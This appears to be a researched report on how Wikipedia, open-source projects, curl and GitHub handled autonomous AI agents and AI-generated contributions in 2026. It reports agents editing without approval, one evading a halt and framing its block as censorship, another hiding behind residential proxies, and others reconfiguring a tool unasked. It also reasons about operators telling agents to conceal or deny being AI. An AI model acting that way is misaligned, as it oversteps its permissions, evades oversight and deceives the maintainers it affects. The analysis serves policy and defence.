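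Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the attempt to halt the agent failed. The Wikipedian describes two attempts and says the first one worked. Gizmodo may have relied on the agent's own writing, which would naturally describe the attempt it got past. The evidence that the first attempt worked is that the agent went quiet, but an editor blocked the account around the same time, which could also explain the silence. The editor named in the complaint searched the public record of the agent's code and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts, which would mean a person was maintaining the agent during the dispute.

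Jacobs's part in the blog posts matters for the same reason. The Wikipedian, which got no reply from the presumed operator, describes the agent as turning to other platforms after Wikipedia blocked it. Malwarebytes adds that the agent first waited 48 hours to calm down, under a rule of its own. But Gizmodo reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. That could mean anything from a passing remark to an instruction, but even the possibility makes the posts poor evidence that the agent resented the block or would have reacted at all if left alone.

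Jacobs decided that the agent should edit Wikipedia because he thought important material was missing and the agent could do a decent job of adding it. By its own account, the agent chose the articles and made the changes without anyone's approval. Jacobs called the block an overreaction.

Ta Nea also describes the block as the first use of Wikipedia's new rule on AI-generated text. That can't be right, because the community adopted the rule on 20 March, two weeks after editors flagged the account. The editors relied on the bot approval requirement, and the older rule on generated text also counted against the agent.

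### The March 2026 guideline on generated text

The older rule prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch, but an editor could still have had a model rewrite half of an existing one. Lebleu proposed a replacement with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove generated text, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) in Wikipedia's own newspaper. The new guideline prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that such text often violates the encyclopedia's core content policies.

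Editors had tried to write a broader rule before, and in 2023 the community had considered a ban too harsh. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), Lebleu explained that contributors had agreed on the need for a change but found each proposal too vague or too rigid. This time the vote was nearly unanimous, at 40 to 2 according to Ta Nea and 44 to 2 according to other reports. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, writes only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits either count.

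The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own. Gizmodo's summary, that editors may not include any generated text, is stricter than the wording Adair quotes. Editors may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know the original language well enough to check the result. According to Ta Nea, reviewers should not penalise people merely because their style resembles a model's, and should check whether the text follows the content policies.

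Wikipedia's guideline is stricter than Matplotlib's policy on AI-assisted contributions. A person who has a model write three paragraphs of an article breaks the rule even if they check every source. The guideline covers only article text, so an automated account that does other work still comes under the bot policy and can get approval. TomWikiAssist would have broken both rules, because it was an unapproved bot and it generated articles.

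The stricter rule makes sense for an encyclopedia, because automated tests can't tell whether a sentence is true. Someone has to find the cited source and read it, and readers may see the sentence before that happens. The drawback is that the guideline applies equally to careful and careless editors. Some editors wanted an even stricter rule. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia's edit histories, told Adair that the guideline wasn't strict enough.

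Lebleu, who had agents in mind as well as people, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor could, even with a model's help.

### Why limits on speed miss an agent

TomWikiAssist edited at the pace and volume of a human editor, according to The Wikipedian. Ta Nea puts its output at dozens of edits, though the agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale".

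Editors had been arguing since mid-February about whether their rules covered such an account. Some thought Wikipedia's provision on "bot-like editing" was enough. It applies to high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person wouldn't make, and editors don't have to prove that a program made them. Others replied that an agent can cause trouble at an ordinary pace, which that provision can miss. But the policy's definition of a bot doesn't mention speed. It generally covers software that makes changes without further human decisions, so TomWikiAssist needed approval even if it made one edit a day.

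Such an agent is hard to notice. Conventional bots are recognizable by their speed, and Wikipedia normally limits approved bots to 20 edits a minute. An agent that made one edit every ten minutes, day and night, would work at 1/200 of that limit and still make 144 edits a day. If a volunteer needed ten minutes to check each edit against its sources, checking a day's edits would take 24 hours. If the operator ran the agent for only eight hours a day to make it look more human, the checking would still take eight hours a day.

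A language model's edits are also harder to check than those of older bots. A faulty script usually makes the same mistake on every page, so an editor who finds one instance knows what to look for and can undo the whole batch. A language model may misread one source, invent the next and summarise the third correctly, so someone has to read every edit.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind, to administrators. According to The Wikipedian, it made AI-generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, which route traffic through other people's home internet connections. These hide where an account is connecting from and make it harder to block by address. HermeneuticMind never identified itself as an agent. It ignored warnings, then stopped editing, and administrators blocked it. The account may have been a person pasting in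 a chatbot's output, but this hardly mattered for stopping the edits. One editor had already made the same point about TomWikiAssist, which some suspected of being a hoax.

TomWikiAssist gave editors far more to argue about than HermeneuticMind did, but it also told them what it was, which model it used and who was supposedly running it. For HermeneuticMind, editors had only the edits to go on. They could block the account to contain it, but they had nobody to ask for repairs.

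Both accounts were caught because their text looked generated, and Wikipedia's newer tools mostly check for similar signs. An edit filter checks each edit against set conditions and can log or stop it. One has checked for possible AI-generated text since December 2025, before either account appeared, but it evidently didn't keep these edits out. Another, in use since 16 September 2026, checks for citations that may have come from an AI. Since 24 September, Wikipedia's visual editor has also shown a warning when someone pastes text that carries hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning may help people who don't know the rule, but it will do little about agents, which can submit text through Wikipedia's programming interface without opening the editor.

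Even a large technical staff may have trouble identifying agents. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported on activity that it attributed to agents operated by OpenAI, and complained of the difficulty and effort involved in making that attribution. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the foundation believes that they were an attempt to misuse the tool to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had asked for approval. (The bot policy allows a very small number of test edits in a sandbox without it, but that doesn't extend to reconfiguring a tool.)

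The foundation also counted millions of automated data requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, its database of facts. Rate limits help against such traffic. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports that OpenAI thanked the foundation for its findings and said it was helping to analyse the activity.

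### Whether blocking a disclosed agent discourages disclosure

Lebleu said of TomWikiAssist, "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open," according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*. ForkLog reports that Lebleu also said other agents have an interest in not revealing themselves.

Wikipedia's approval rule, like Matplotlib's rule, created an incentive to hide agents. Let *V* be what an operator gains if a hidden agent goes undetected, *p* the chance that editors catch it, and *L* what the operator loses if they do. Hiding is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average, and disclosing is worth *r*, the value of whatever role editors allow a disclosed agent. A self-interested operator discloses only if *r* is larger.

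For an agent whose operator wants it to write articles, *r* is zero because editors will block it. *L* is also close to zero if the operator can open another account for free. Hiding is then the better choice for the operator whenever it has any chance of success, even if the filters catch 95% of hidden agents. The table sets *V* at 100 to show how much each change would help. This figure and the others are invented.

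| Value of the disclosed role (*r*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Disclosure pays if editors catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never pays |
| 0 | 50 | 67% of hidden agents |
| 30 | 0 | 70% |
| 30 | 50 | 47% |

The sums leave out the edits a hidden agent makes before anyone catches it, and those edits make hiding more attractive. The sums also assume that the operator decides whether the agent hides. TomWikiAssist may have admitted to being an AI because its model tends to answer that question honestly, and no source reports that Jacobs told it to admit or deny it. An operator who reads about the case could tell the next agent to deny being an AI.

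Disclosure may have made little difference to TomWikiAssist's block. Volunteers had flagged the text before the agent confirmed anything, and administrators can act on a suspicion that an account is an unapproved bot. They also blocked HermeneuticMind, which disclosed nothing. This is somewhat reassuring, but editors noticed both agents, and there may be others that nobody has found.

The editors also had a reasonable answer to the charge that they were punishing honesty. Wikipedia requires operators to disclose a bot and request approval before it starts, but TomWikiAssist confirmed that it was a bot only after someone challenged it. Letting it continue would have rewarded operators for skipping the request and confessing when caught. An operator who applies first and has a suitable task benefits from disclosure, because the bot flag brings privileges that a hidden account doesn't have.

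So the incentive to hide is strongest for operators who want their agents to do something Wikipedia won't approve. Editors could weaken that incentive by offering these operators a smaller task that they would still find worthwhile. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, proposed in 2025 that AI could find inconsistencies in articles and point out missing information, and in June 2026 he suggested that agents alert human editors. Such a task would add no generated text to articles and would fit the bot policy fairly well. The operator could describe it precisely and run a trial on a few hundred articles, and editors could count how many alerts were correct.

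It might even have suited Jacobs, whose stated complaint was that important material was missing. But volunteers would have to read the alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to check and one in ten leads to a correction, they would spend 50 minutes on every correction, which may be worse than looking for errors themselves. A trial would show whether the rate was good enough, and under the existing policy the approvals group could refuse the task if it wasn't. An operator who wanted a whole article published would still have reason to hide the agent. Editors would need to catch more of these hidden agents or find a way to penalize their operators.

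## What open-source projects' written policies say about autonomous agents

Unlike Wikipedia, which has one bot policy and one group of editors who rule on requests, open-source projects have no common rulebook. Each project or foundation writes its own policy, and most of these policies are very new. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, traced the history of 92 files devoted to rules on AI. Projects created eight of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and have already revised about half.

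### What the surveys counted

The largest survey, by Hora and colleagues, is from September 2026. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found rules on AI in 245, about 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand. Of these, 234 (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 42 (14.9%) forbid it. By contrast, Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* ends with the view that open-source projects are increasingly banning these tools.

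The 83.3% mostly describes AI-assisted contributions, so other counts are more useful for autonomous agents. Of the 281 policies, 189 require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code, and only three permit full automation. Hora and colleagues also counted 26 explicit bans on agents, which is about 9% of the policies. They report 13.8% because they divide by the 188 measures against poor AI submissions that they found. Their conclusion that agents remain "largely forbidden" therefore relies on treating a demand for human involvement as a ban on agents. Most maintainers would probably accept that reading, but some may not have had agents in mind when they wrote the rule.

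Two of the three researchers, Hora and Robbes, had published a smaller study in May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). They examined 1,000 repositories and found 118 policies, 78% of which allowed AI-assisted contributions. In the September paper, the three researchers cite the rise from 78% to 83.3% as an early sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. But the categories changed between the two studies. In May, the researchers judged that 51% of policies "welcomed" AI, and in September that only 7.1% "encouraged" it, a drop too large to reflect a real change in four months. They also counted policies that "discouraged" AI in May but those that "forbade" it in September. The disclosure figures (51% and 48.8%) are similar, but the May count of projects that require disclosure includes Electron, whose policy only encourages it.

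Yang and colleagues, whose study of 67 projects covers policies up to February 2026, did not try to measure how common any rule is. They screened the 800 most popular repositories, kept the 37 with explicit rules on AI, and followed links from those to find 30 more. This is a good way to collect different kinds of rules, but it favours projects that cite one another. They classified each project by its main reasoning:

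- 14 projects hold that AI-generated material should not enter review at all.
- 40 admit it under special conditions, such as disclosure.
- 13 apply their ordinary quality standards regardless of the tools a contributor used.

The 14 prohibitionist projects make up 21% of the sample. This figure isn't comparable with the 14.9% in the September survey, because Yang and colleagues classified a project's whole approach, while Hora and colleagues classified its rule on code. Many projects mix approaches. Of the 40 that allow AI under conditions, 43% exclude some kinds of AI material, such as fully generated pull requests.

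*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares only six organisations, but in much more detail. It scores each policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects: disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and the workload of maintainers. A policy scores 0 if it omits the subject, 3 if it has a mandatory rule, 4 if that rule also addresses autonomous agents, and 5 if there is also a way to verify or enforce it. The six scores add up to a "Policy Maturity Score" out of 30.

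| Organisation | Disclosure | Responsibility | Oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Matplotlib | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The totals are hard to interpret. Matplotlib and OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, both score 18, but Matplotlib bans agents and may report offenders to GitHub, whereas OpenInfra has no such ban and gains its points from detailed labels and licensing advice. Apache's score of 4 for licensing also departs from the scale, because a 4 is meant for rules that address agents, and Manita and Amari report that only LLVM and Matplotlib address them explicitly. The workload column is more informative. No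 organisation scored above 2 in it, because none of the six limited how much a contributor could submit.

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had adopted its policy only weeks before the agent from the Matplotlib dispute sent it a pull request in February 2026. The policy assumed that a person was operating the AI tool, and contributors pointed out that it did not cover an agent acting alone. They rejected the request anyway. The next day Manita, who co-wrote the comparison and so has a stake in it, proposed an explicit rule on agents, but the proposal was closed in March without being merged. An explicit rule might have saved some discussion, but the maintainers were able to refuse the code without one.

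### Bans on all generated content

The projects behind the programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp refuse all AI-generated material. Hora and colleagues found 15 policies this strict. Some projects ban it because of copyright. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of the hardware emulator QEMU exclude AI output because its copyright and licence status is legally unsettled. The developers of the operating system NetBSD presume that generated code is "tainted", but their core team can approve exceptions in writing.

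Under a total ban, maintainers have to decide only whether a model wrote the submission, not whether a person approved it. They can rarely tell from the finished code. QEMU's developers decline anything they believe contains AI output, so they don't need proof. This makes the rule easy to enforce, but maintainers may reject honest people who can't prove that they wrote their own code.

Godot, a free video game engine, comes close to banning AI contributions entirely. It announced stricter rules on 30 June 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026). The earlier text of its *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI use, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI, and required contributors to disclose any other use. In the announcement, Godot (2026) promised to require people to write all substantial code themselves.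 Contributors may use AI for menial tasks such as code completion or find-and-replace, but must disclose any use of it in writing code. They may not use it to write messages to other people, except to machine-translate their own words.

Godot already excluded autonomous agents from its GitHub repository with what it calls an "auto-ban", and it is keeping that penalty. The ban comes without a warning and is one of the harshest responses in these policies, but a person or a tool still has to recognise the agent first.

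Godot's reasons are mostly about its reviewers, who are too few and found it demoralising to write feedback that taught nobody. An agent with a memory file can record a correction and apply it next time, so for such agents the announcement's claim that language models can't learn from specific feedback is too strong. But the operator's agent keeps the correction, and Godot doesn't gain a future reviewer.

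Another new Godot rule applies regardless of the tools a contributor uses. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs a maintainer's permission before submitting a new feature or a major restructuring of the code, but can start with bug fixes and documentation. Maintainers can detect a breach by counting the contributor's merged pull requests. The restriction ends with the fourth merge, which autonomous agents can't reach because Godot bans them.

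Godot also had to define "substantial". Hora and colleagues quote the definition, which is based on complexity, risk and the contributor's experience. A change of under 15 lines is presumed trivial. This threshold is a rough measure of risk, since a model can introduce a serious bug in one line, but it gives contributors something definite to check before they submit.

### Bans on autonomous agents alone

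More projects accept AI-assisted code but refuse agents that act by themselves. The code editor Zed and the Python tool uv have this rule, and the command-line tool Starship's version names OpenClaw. *AI usage* (2026), the policy for Google's Benchmark library, defines a contribution as any interaction with the project that others can observe, so its ban also covers comments and bug reports. Violators may face repercussions without notice.

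DSPy, a Stanford library for building programs out of language models, bans pull requests, issues and reviews from fully autonomous agents. Its maintainers close such submissions without review and may permanently ban the account.

Breaches of this kind of rule are harder to detect than breaches of a total ban. If the same model writes the same 20 lines for two accounts and a person approves only one of the submissions, only the other breaks the rule. Maintainers can't see that difference in the code, so they have to judge from the account's profile, its working hours or the number of requests it opens. Manita and Amari separate autonomous agents from "semi-autonomous" ones, whose operators approve the final submission. Under that definition, an agent is semi-autonomous even if its operator approves forty requests without reading them, though reviewers get the same forty requests they would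 get from an autonomous agent.

Some projects have rules that maintainers can enforce without knowing whether a human or an agent is behind an account. Requests, a popular Python library, permanently bans accounts for bot-like behaviour such as mass pull requests, "whether they belong to a human or not". Maintainers can see that behaviour directly, although an agent that submits one change a day would escape the ban.

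The testing tool Vitest is gentler with submissions that seem to have had no human involvement. Maintainers label them "maybe automated", and the project closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Labeling takes a maintainer a few seconds, and a wrongly suspected newcomer can fix the mistake with one reply. An agent can also reply, so the rule mainly removes submissions that nobody is following up. Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, also starts with a milder penalty by closing poor AI work, and it bans contributors who keep submitting it.

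### Disclosure and credit lines

Of the 281 policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 4.6% explicitly say they don't have to. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code can check it more closely. Projects most often want the disclosure in the pull request description or in the commit message, the short note that stays with a change in the project's history.

The Linux kernel records AI use in a credit line in the commit message, which its policy presents as a way to track AI's growing role in the kernel's development. According to Hackaday, the human submitter is responsible for any use of AI. The kernel's developers recently dropped the requirement to name the model because they didn't want to give "free advertising to proprietary software companies". As a result, if one model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, nobody can search the history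 for the changes it helped to write.

Other projects have different and sometimes conflicting disclosure formats. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires an "Assisted-by" line with the agent and the model version, and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by". The Requests project asks contributors to remove such lines, and the game engine Bevy allows only humans as authors or co-authors of a commit. An agent that always adds the same line will break some project's rules, even if its operator wants to be open about using it.

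Projects also act on suspicion when enforcing disclosure rules, because only the contributor knows for certain whether a disclosure is missing. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects pull requests that it suspects of hiding that use. Blender's *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* would let reviewers close a request without review if they strongly suspected that it broke the policy. The graphics project Linebender warns that if contributors admit to using a model only after prodding, reviewers will tend to assume that they are still understating their use.

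Deno's policy gives honest people a good reason to disclose, because they lose nothing by doing so. At DSPy or Godot, the operator of an autonomous agent has the same incentive to hide the agent as an operator on Wikipedia does. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to work much better for AI-assisted contributions than for agents.

### A person who understands the change

LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has a policy that relies more on the person behind a contribution. Contributors must read and review generated code before asking anyone else to, take full responsibility for it, and be able to answer questions about it. The policy also bans autonomous agents and the use of AI on beginner issues. Manita and Amari trace the policy to an increase in nuisance contributions during 2025, so it predates the Matplotlib dispute.

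This rule is easier to enforce than disclosure because a reviewer can ask why the contributor chose one approach over another. But asking takes up review time, and a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot. Manita and Amari read LLVM's rule as requiring contributors to answer without the AI's help, and gave it a 5 for oversight. The passage they quote requires only that contributors be able to answer. Enforcement is up to LLVM's maintainers.

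Such questions would test contributors' understanding better if projects banned AI-generated messages. Hora and colleagues found such a ban in 78 policies, including some from projects that welcome AI-written code. Even honest answers can mislead because, in Linebender's experience, people overestimate how well they understand what an agent has produced.

A policy can require a responsible person without requiring that person to approve every action. The contribution policy of Drupal, a system for building websites, aims to ensure that a real person takes responsibility for every submission. An operator could promise to answer questions within a day and repair any damage, then let the agent work unattended. Wikipedia accepts roughly that promise from the operators of approved bots. It wouldn't be enough for LLVM, which requires contributors to read the code before anyone else reviews it.

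### Instructions addressed to the agent

A few projects also address agents directly. The contribution guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, says that an agent working without human oversight should stop and update its memory or configuration to exclude llama.cpp from its targets. The project's *AGENTS.md*, in a copy kept by the operating system Debian, says that an agent working with a person should tell them that the project doesn't accept AI-generated pull requests, and encourage them to read the guidelines and search existing issues.

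The instruction to update memory is unusual because it is meant to make a refusal last beyond one session. It might work on an agent that keeps notes and can edit them, but a stateless agent would have to read the instruction again on every visit. An agent that accepts instructions from any repository it visits is easy to hijack, so a careful operator may have good reason to stop it from changing its memory at a stranger's request.

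Neither instruction carries a penalty that would affect an agent, but llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md* lets maintainers decline to review a pull request, or close it, if the contributor has not followed the guide. DSPy's maintainers tell agents not to open pull requests and to have their users submit the work instead. The user then becomes the contributor and can read the work before submitting it, though this helps only if they do read it.

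It is difficult to know how often such instructions work, because maintainers see the agents that miss or ignore the file but not those that read it and leave. Researchers could measure compliance by sending agents to copies of a repository with and without the instructions. Hora and colleagues found only four policies that list agent instructions as a measure against poor AI submissions, so there is little experience to learn from.

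Hora and colleagues report in their survey that the developers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed their ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for coding agents to AGENTS.md. The project now tries to improve the work that agents produce instead of banning it. The survey does not cover the results of this change. One way to assess them would be to compare the share of AI-generated pull requests that NetBox merged, and the time spent reviewing them, before and after the change.

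Hora and colleagues suggest that other projects may follow as the tools improve. That is plausible, but the revisions they recorded don't show it yet. Of the 31 revisions whose reasons they could identify, they classed three as restricting AI use. One explicitly forbids agents from interacting with the repository, and the other two keep AI away from easy issues that come with instructions.

### Whether projects may exclude agents as a class

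A ban on autonomous agents excludes any that would have done good work. The agent at Matplotlib called this prejudice. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully against indiscriminate exclusion. They focus mainly on commercial platforms, such as a shop that blocks customers' agents to protect its own business, and propose three principles.

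Delegation means that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. The agent, like a browser, is a tool for exercising the user's right. It has no right of its own, and the user's limits apply to it too.

Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. If a person could use the service anonymously, an agent need only show that somebody authorised it.

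Under proportional restriction, a platform may limit agents in response to a concrete risk, supported by past incidents or by tests that show how the harm would occur. The restriction must serve its purpose, be the mildest way to achieve it, and do no more harm than good. Server load, fraud and privacy can justify restrictions, but speculation and protecting a platform's market position can't. Pattison and colleagues also accept that some online spaces, such as support groups, may exist for humans, though they would treat these as exceptions that need a specific justification.

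They apply this to TomWikiAssist, which they describe as relatively well behaved. They write that one such agent may not be a serious problem, but hundreds could quickly overwhelm Wikipedia's volunteers. They conclude that Wikipedia's response was fully compatible with their principles, which allow a site to block agents when it can demonstrate harm.

This conclusion seems right, but the reason is weak because, by their own description, this agent had done little harm. A better reason is that Wikipedia did not exclude agents as a class. The operator could have applied for approval but hadn't, and he still could after the block. Wikipedia's ban on generated article text is harder to defend on these principles, and would have to be justified by the effort of checking the text.

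The delegation principle gives an agent's operator very little claim on a maintainer's time. An agent can exercise only the rights its operator already has, and nobody has a right to a review. llama.cpp's maintainers, for instance, may decline to review a contribution for any reason. At most, an operator could claim that the agent may submit a request, because the operator may submit one too.

The comparison with a browser makes even that claim look stronger than it is. A website loses little if a person's agent reads a page for them, but a maintainer who reviews a pull request gives up half an hour and expects something back, such as answers to questions or, occasionally, a new colleague. An agent can't take the person's place in that exchange, just as a friend can collect a patient's prescription but can't be examined for them. Pattison and colleagues also defend agents by arguing that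 an operator can confine them to what the user would be able and entitled to do. By that reasoning, someone who could write two good changes in an evening could delegate two but not forty.

Users also need less protection from a volunteer project than from a large platform. If a project refuses an agent's patch, the agent's operator can still copy the code under its open licence and use the patch, losing only the maintainers' work, which they had no right to. A shop's customer can't take its stock elsewhere when the shop blocks their agent.

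So maintainers may exclude agents as a class without wronging the agents' operators. They might still want to know whether a ban is proportionate, because a disproportionate one may also be a poor way to save time.

The most likely failure is that the ban doesn't serve its purpose, because it may remove only the agents that identify themselves. In an invented example, 40 agents each send a project one pull request a week, ten of them identify themselves, and each request takes half an hour to review. Three of the ten disclosed requests are usable, and so are three of the thirty hidden ones. The project spends 5 hours a week reviewing the disclosed requests (1 hour 40 minutes per usable change) and 15 hours reviewing the hidden ones (5 hours per usable change). A ban that removes only the disclosed agents saves 5 hours a week but loses the better group. None of the four surveys measured whether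 agents that identify themselves submit better work. If their work is equally bad, the ban at least saves those 5 hours.

Maintainers could meet many of their aims with narrower rules. They can require a named operator so that someone answers for the code. They can reserve beginner issues for people to help train newcomers, as LLVM does. They can also limit volume by capping the number of open pull requests. The maintainers of Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, generally want contributors to have no more than three open at once. Linebender decided against a complete ban on AI agents because they can produce high-quality code.

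Somebody has to run these alternatives. Wikipedia has its Bot Approvals Group, but a library with two maintainers would have to take the time from reviewing. A flat ban may well be the mildest rule such a project has time to enforce. A larger project such as Godot has less reason for a permanent ban. It could keep the ban as its default and let operators apply for permission to use an agent on a specific task, much as NetBSD's core team can approve generated code. It would also have to limit the number of applications, because agents can write those too.

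## curl, GitHub and tldraw: closing, limiting or redirecting contributions

A written policy helps only if maintainers have time to apply it. Some projects have therefore tried to reduce the number of submissions they receive, whether produced by people or AI. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. GitHub let projects limit or refuse pull requests, and the makers of tldraw, a drawing library, stopped accepting code from outsiders.

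### Why curl ended its bug bounty

Phones, cars, televisions and online services use curl to move data over the internet. In April 2019 its developers started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, put the rewards at roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. An outside fund supplied the money. The scheme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time he announced its end in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

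In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. From 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the developers had to read more than twenty reports to find one real flaw. Stenberg blamed AI slop, weaker reports from people (whom he suspected AI had also misled), and reporters who exaggerated and argued about their findings but rarely helped fix anything.

curl was already banning and publicly ridiculing people who sent it slop, but this evidently didn't stop them. A ban does little to deter most reporters because, as Stenberg explains on the blog that carries *Scrutinize our assessments*, most reports come from people who have never sent curl anything before, and many use pseudonyms. Ending the bounty removed the payment a false report might earn, which affects reporters with new accounts as much as anyone else, but it also removed the reward for good researchers. Stenberg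 considered charging a small fee per report, but thought that international payments would be a burden and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

He suspected the money was attracting the bad reports. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise, so the money can't be the whole explanation.

### What happened to curl's reports afterwards

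The number of reports fell at first and then climbed past its old level. By late May, with the bounty still closed, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*.

Even the early fall in reports is hard to interpret, because when the bounty ended on 31 January, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports, to GitHub. In February Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially", but he wondered whether some reporters hadn't found the new address. The developers disliked GitHub's reporting system, which didn't let them publish invalid reports or write private notes to each other. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March.

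The quality of the reports improved greatly. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts the average share of confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 above 11%, and about another 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. Invented reports have almost disappeared since spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but AI tools also improved during those months. In *Daniel's week* (2026), an April newsletter, Stenberg described an informal poll in which more than twenty other projects confirmed getting more reports of decent quality. Those projects had presumably not all just ended a bounty, so better tools are the likelier cause.

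Better reports made the maintainers busier, because for each real flaw somebody has to verify the claim, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish a detailed warning. The bounty had produced about one confirmed vulnerability a month over almost seven years. In late May, Stenberg expected curl to have published thirty vulnerabilities in less than half a year. He was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had become concerned about his hours.

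For all of July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to reviewing pull requests and writing code. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records one stray report, sent to his private email address, and no emergency. But he couldn't yet tell whether the pause had prevented any reports or only delayed them, and the other security teams he belonged to had seen no real slowdown.

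On 26 October the curl project began asking reporters to disclose less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg expected each report to take the same amount of work, shared among more people. Attackers would also learn of those flaws slightly earlier.

A permanent refusal would have been dangerous. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with the company's AI scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl's developers rated it high severity. In May Stenberg had noted that the last flaw with that rating dated from October 2023.

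### GitHub's limits on pull requests

Pull requests had caused curl much less trouble than security reports. About 200 automated checks run on each pull request, and the maintainers don't need to look at it until the checks pass. A project with fewer checks needs some other way to keep its queue manageable.

In February 2026 GitHub gave every project two ways to restrict pull requests, and in June it added a cap on how many each person can have open. Also in June, it let projects limit issue creation to collaborators (people with write access to the repository), as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports.

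| Setting | Who can still submit | What happens to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests off | Nobody | The page that lists pull requests disappears, so they can't see existing ones either |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Collaborators | They can read pull requests but not open them |
| Cap on open pull requests | Everyone, up to the cap; collaborators and people on a bypass list have no cap | They must wait for a merge, or close one of their own, before opening another |
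| Issues from collaborators only | Collaborators | They can't open issues, even through GitHub's Copilot assistant |

The details of the February settings come from GitHub's *New release*. Since August, organisations have been able to set one pull request limit for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

If someone's coding agent opens a pull request, it counts towards that person's cap, which is sensible when the two share an account. But GitHub explained in its June announcement that an agent with its own account gets its own allowance and that draft pull requests don't count.

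Maintainers write the bypass list by hand. GitHub planned to automatically exempt people with an older account, an earlier merged pull request or membership of the organisation. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026) reports that GitHub added exemptions for account age and merged pull requests on 28 October, and that meeting either condition is enough.

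Maintainers quoted by GitHub are pleased with the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building agents, says he is much more willing to review a pull request when its author hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a software installer, says enthusiastic users had long sent many near-identical requests and AI had made this worse. OpenClaw's own maintainers were getting so many requests that they had built anti-spam bots. GitHub chose these comments for a post promoting the feature, and the post gives no figures for queues or reviewing time before and after the cap.

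The cap limits how many requests an account can have open at once, not how many it can send in a day. If the cap is two and maintainers close each bad request in six hours, an agent working around the clock can send eight a day. Maintainers who respond more slowly get fewer, so the cap rewards slow responses. The cap also applies to each project separately. The agent that attacked Matplotlib's maintainer had copied 26 projects and could have opened a request in each without reaching any cap. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is looking for ways to close it.

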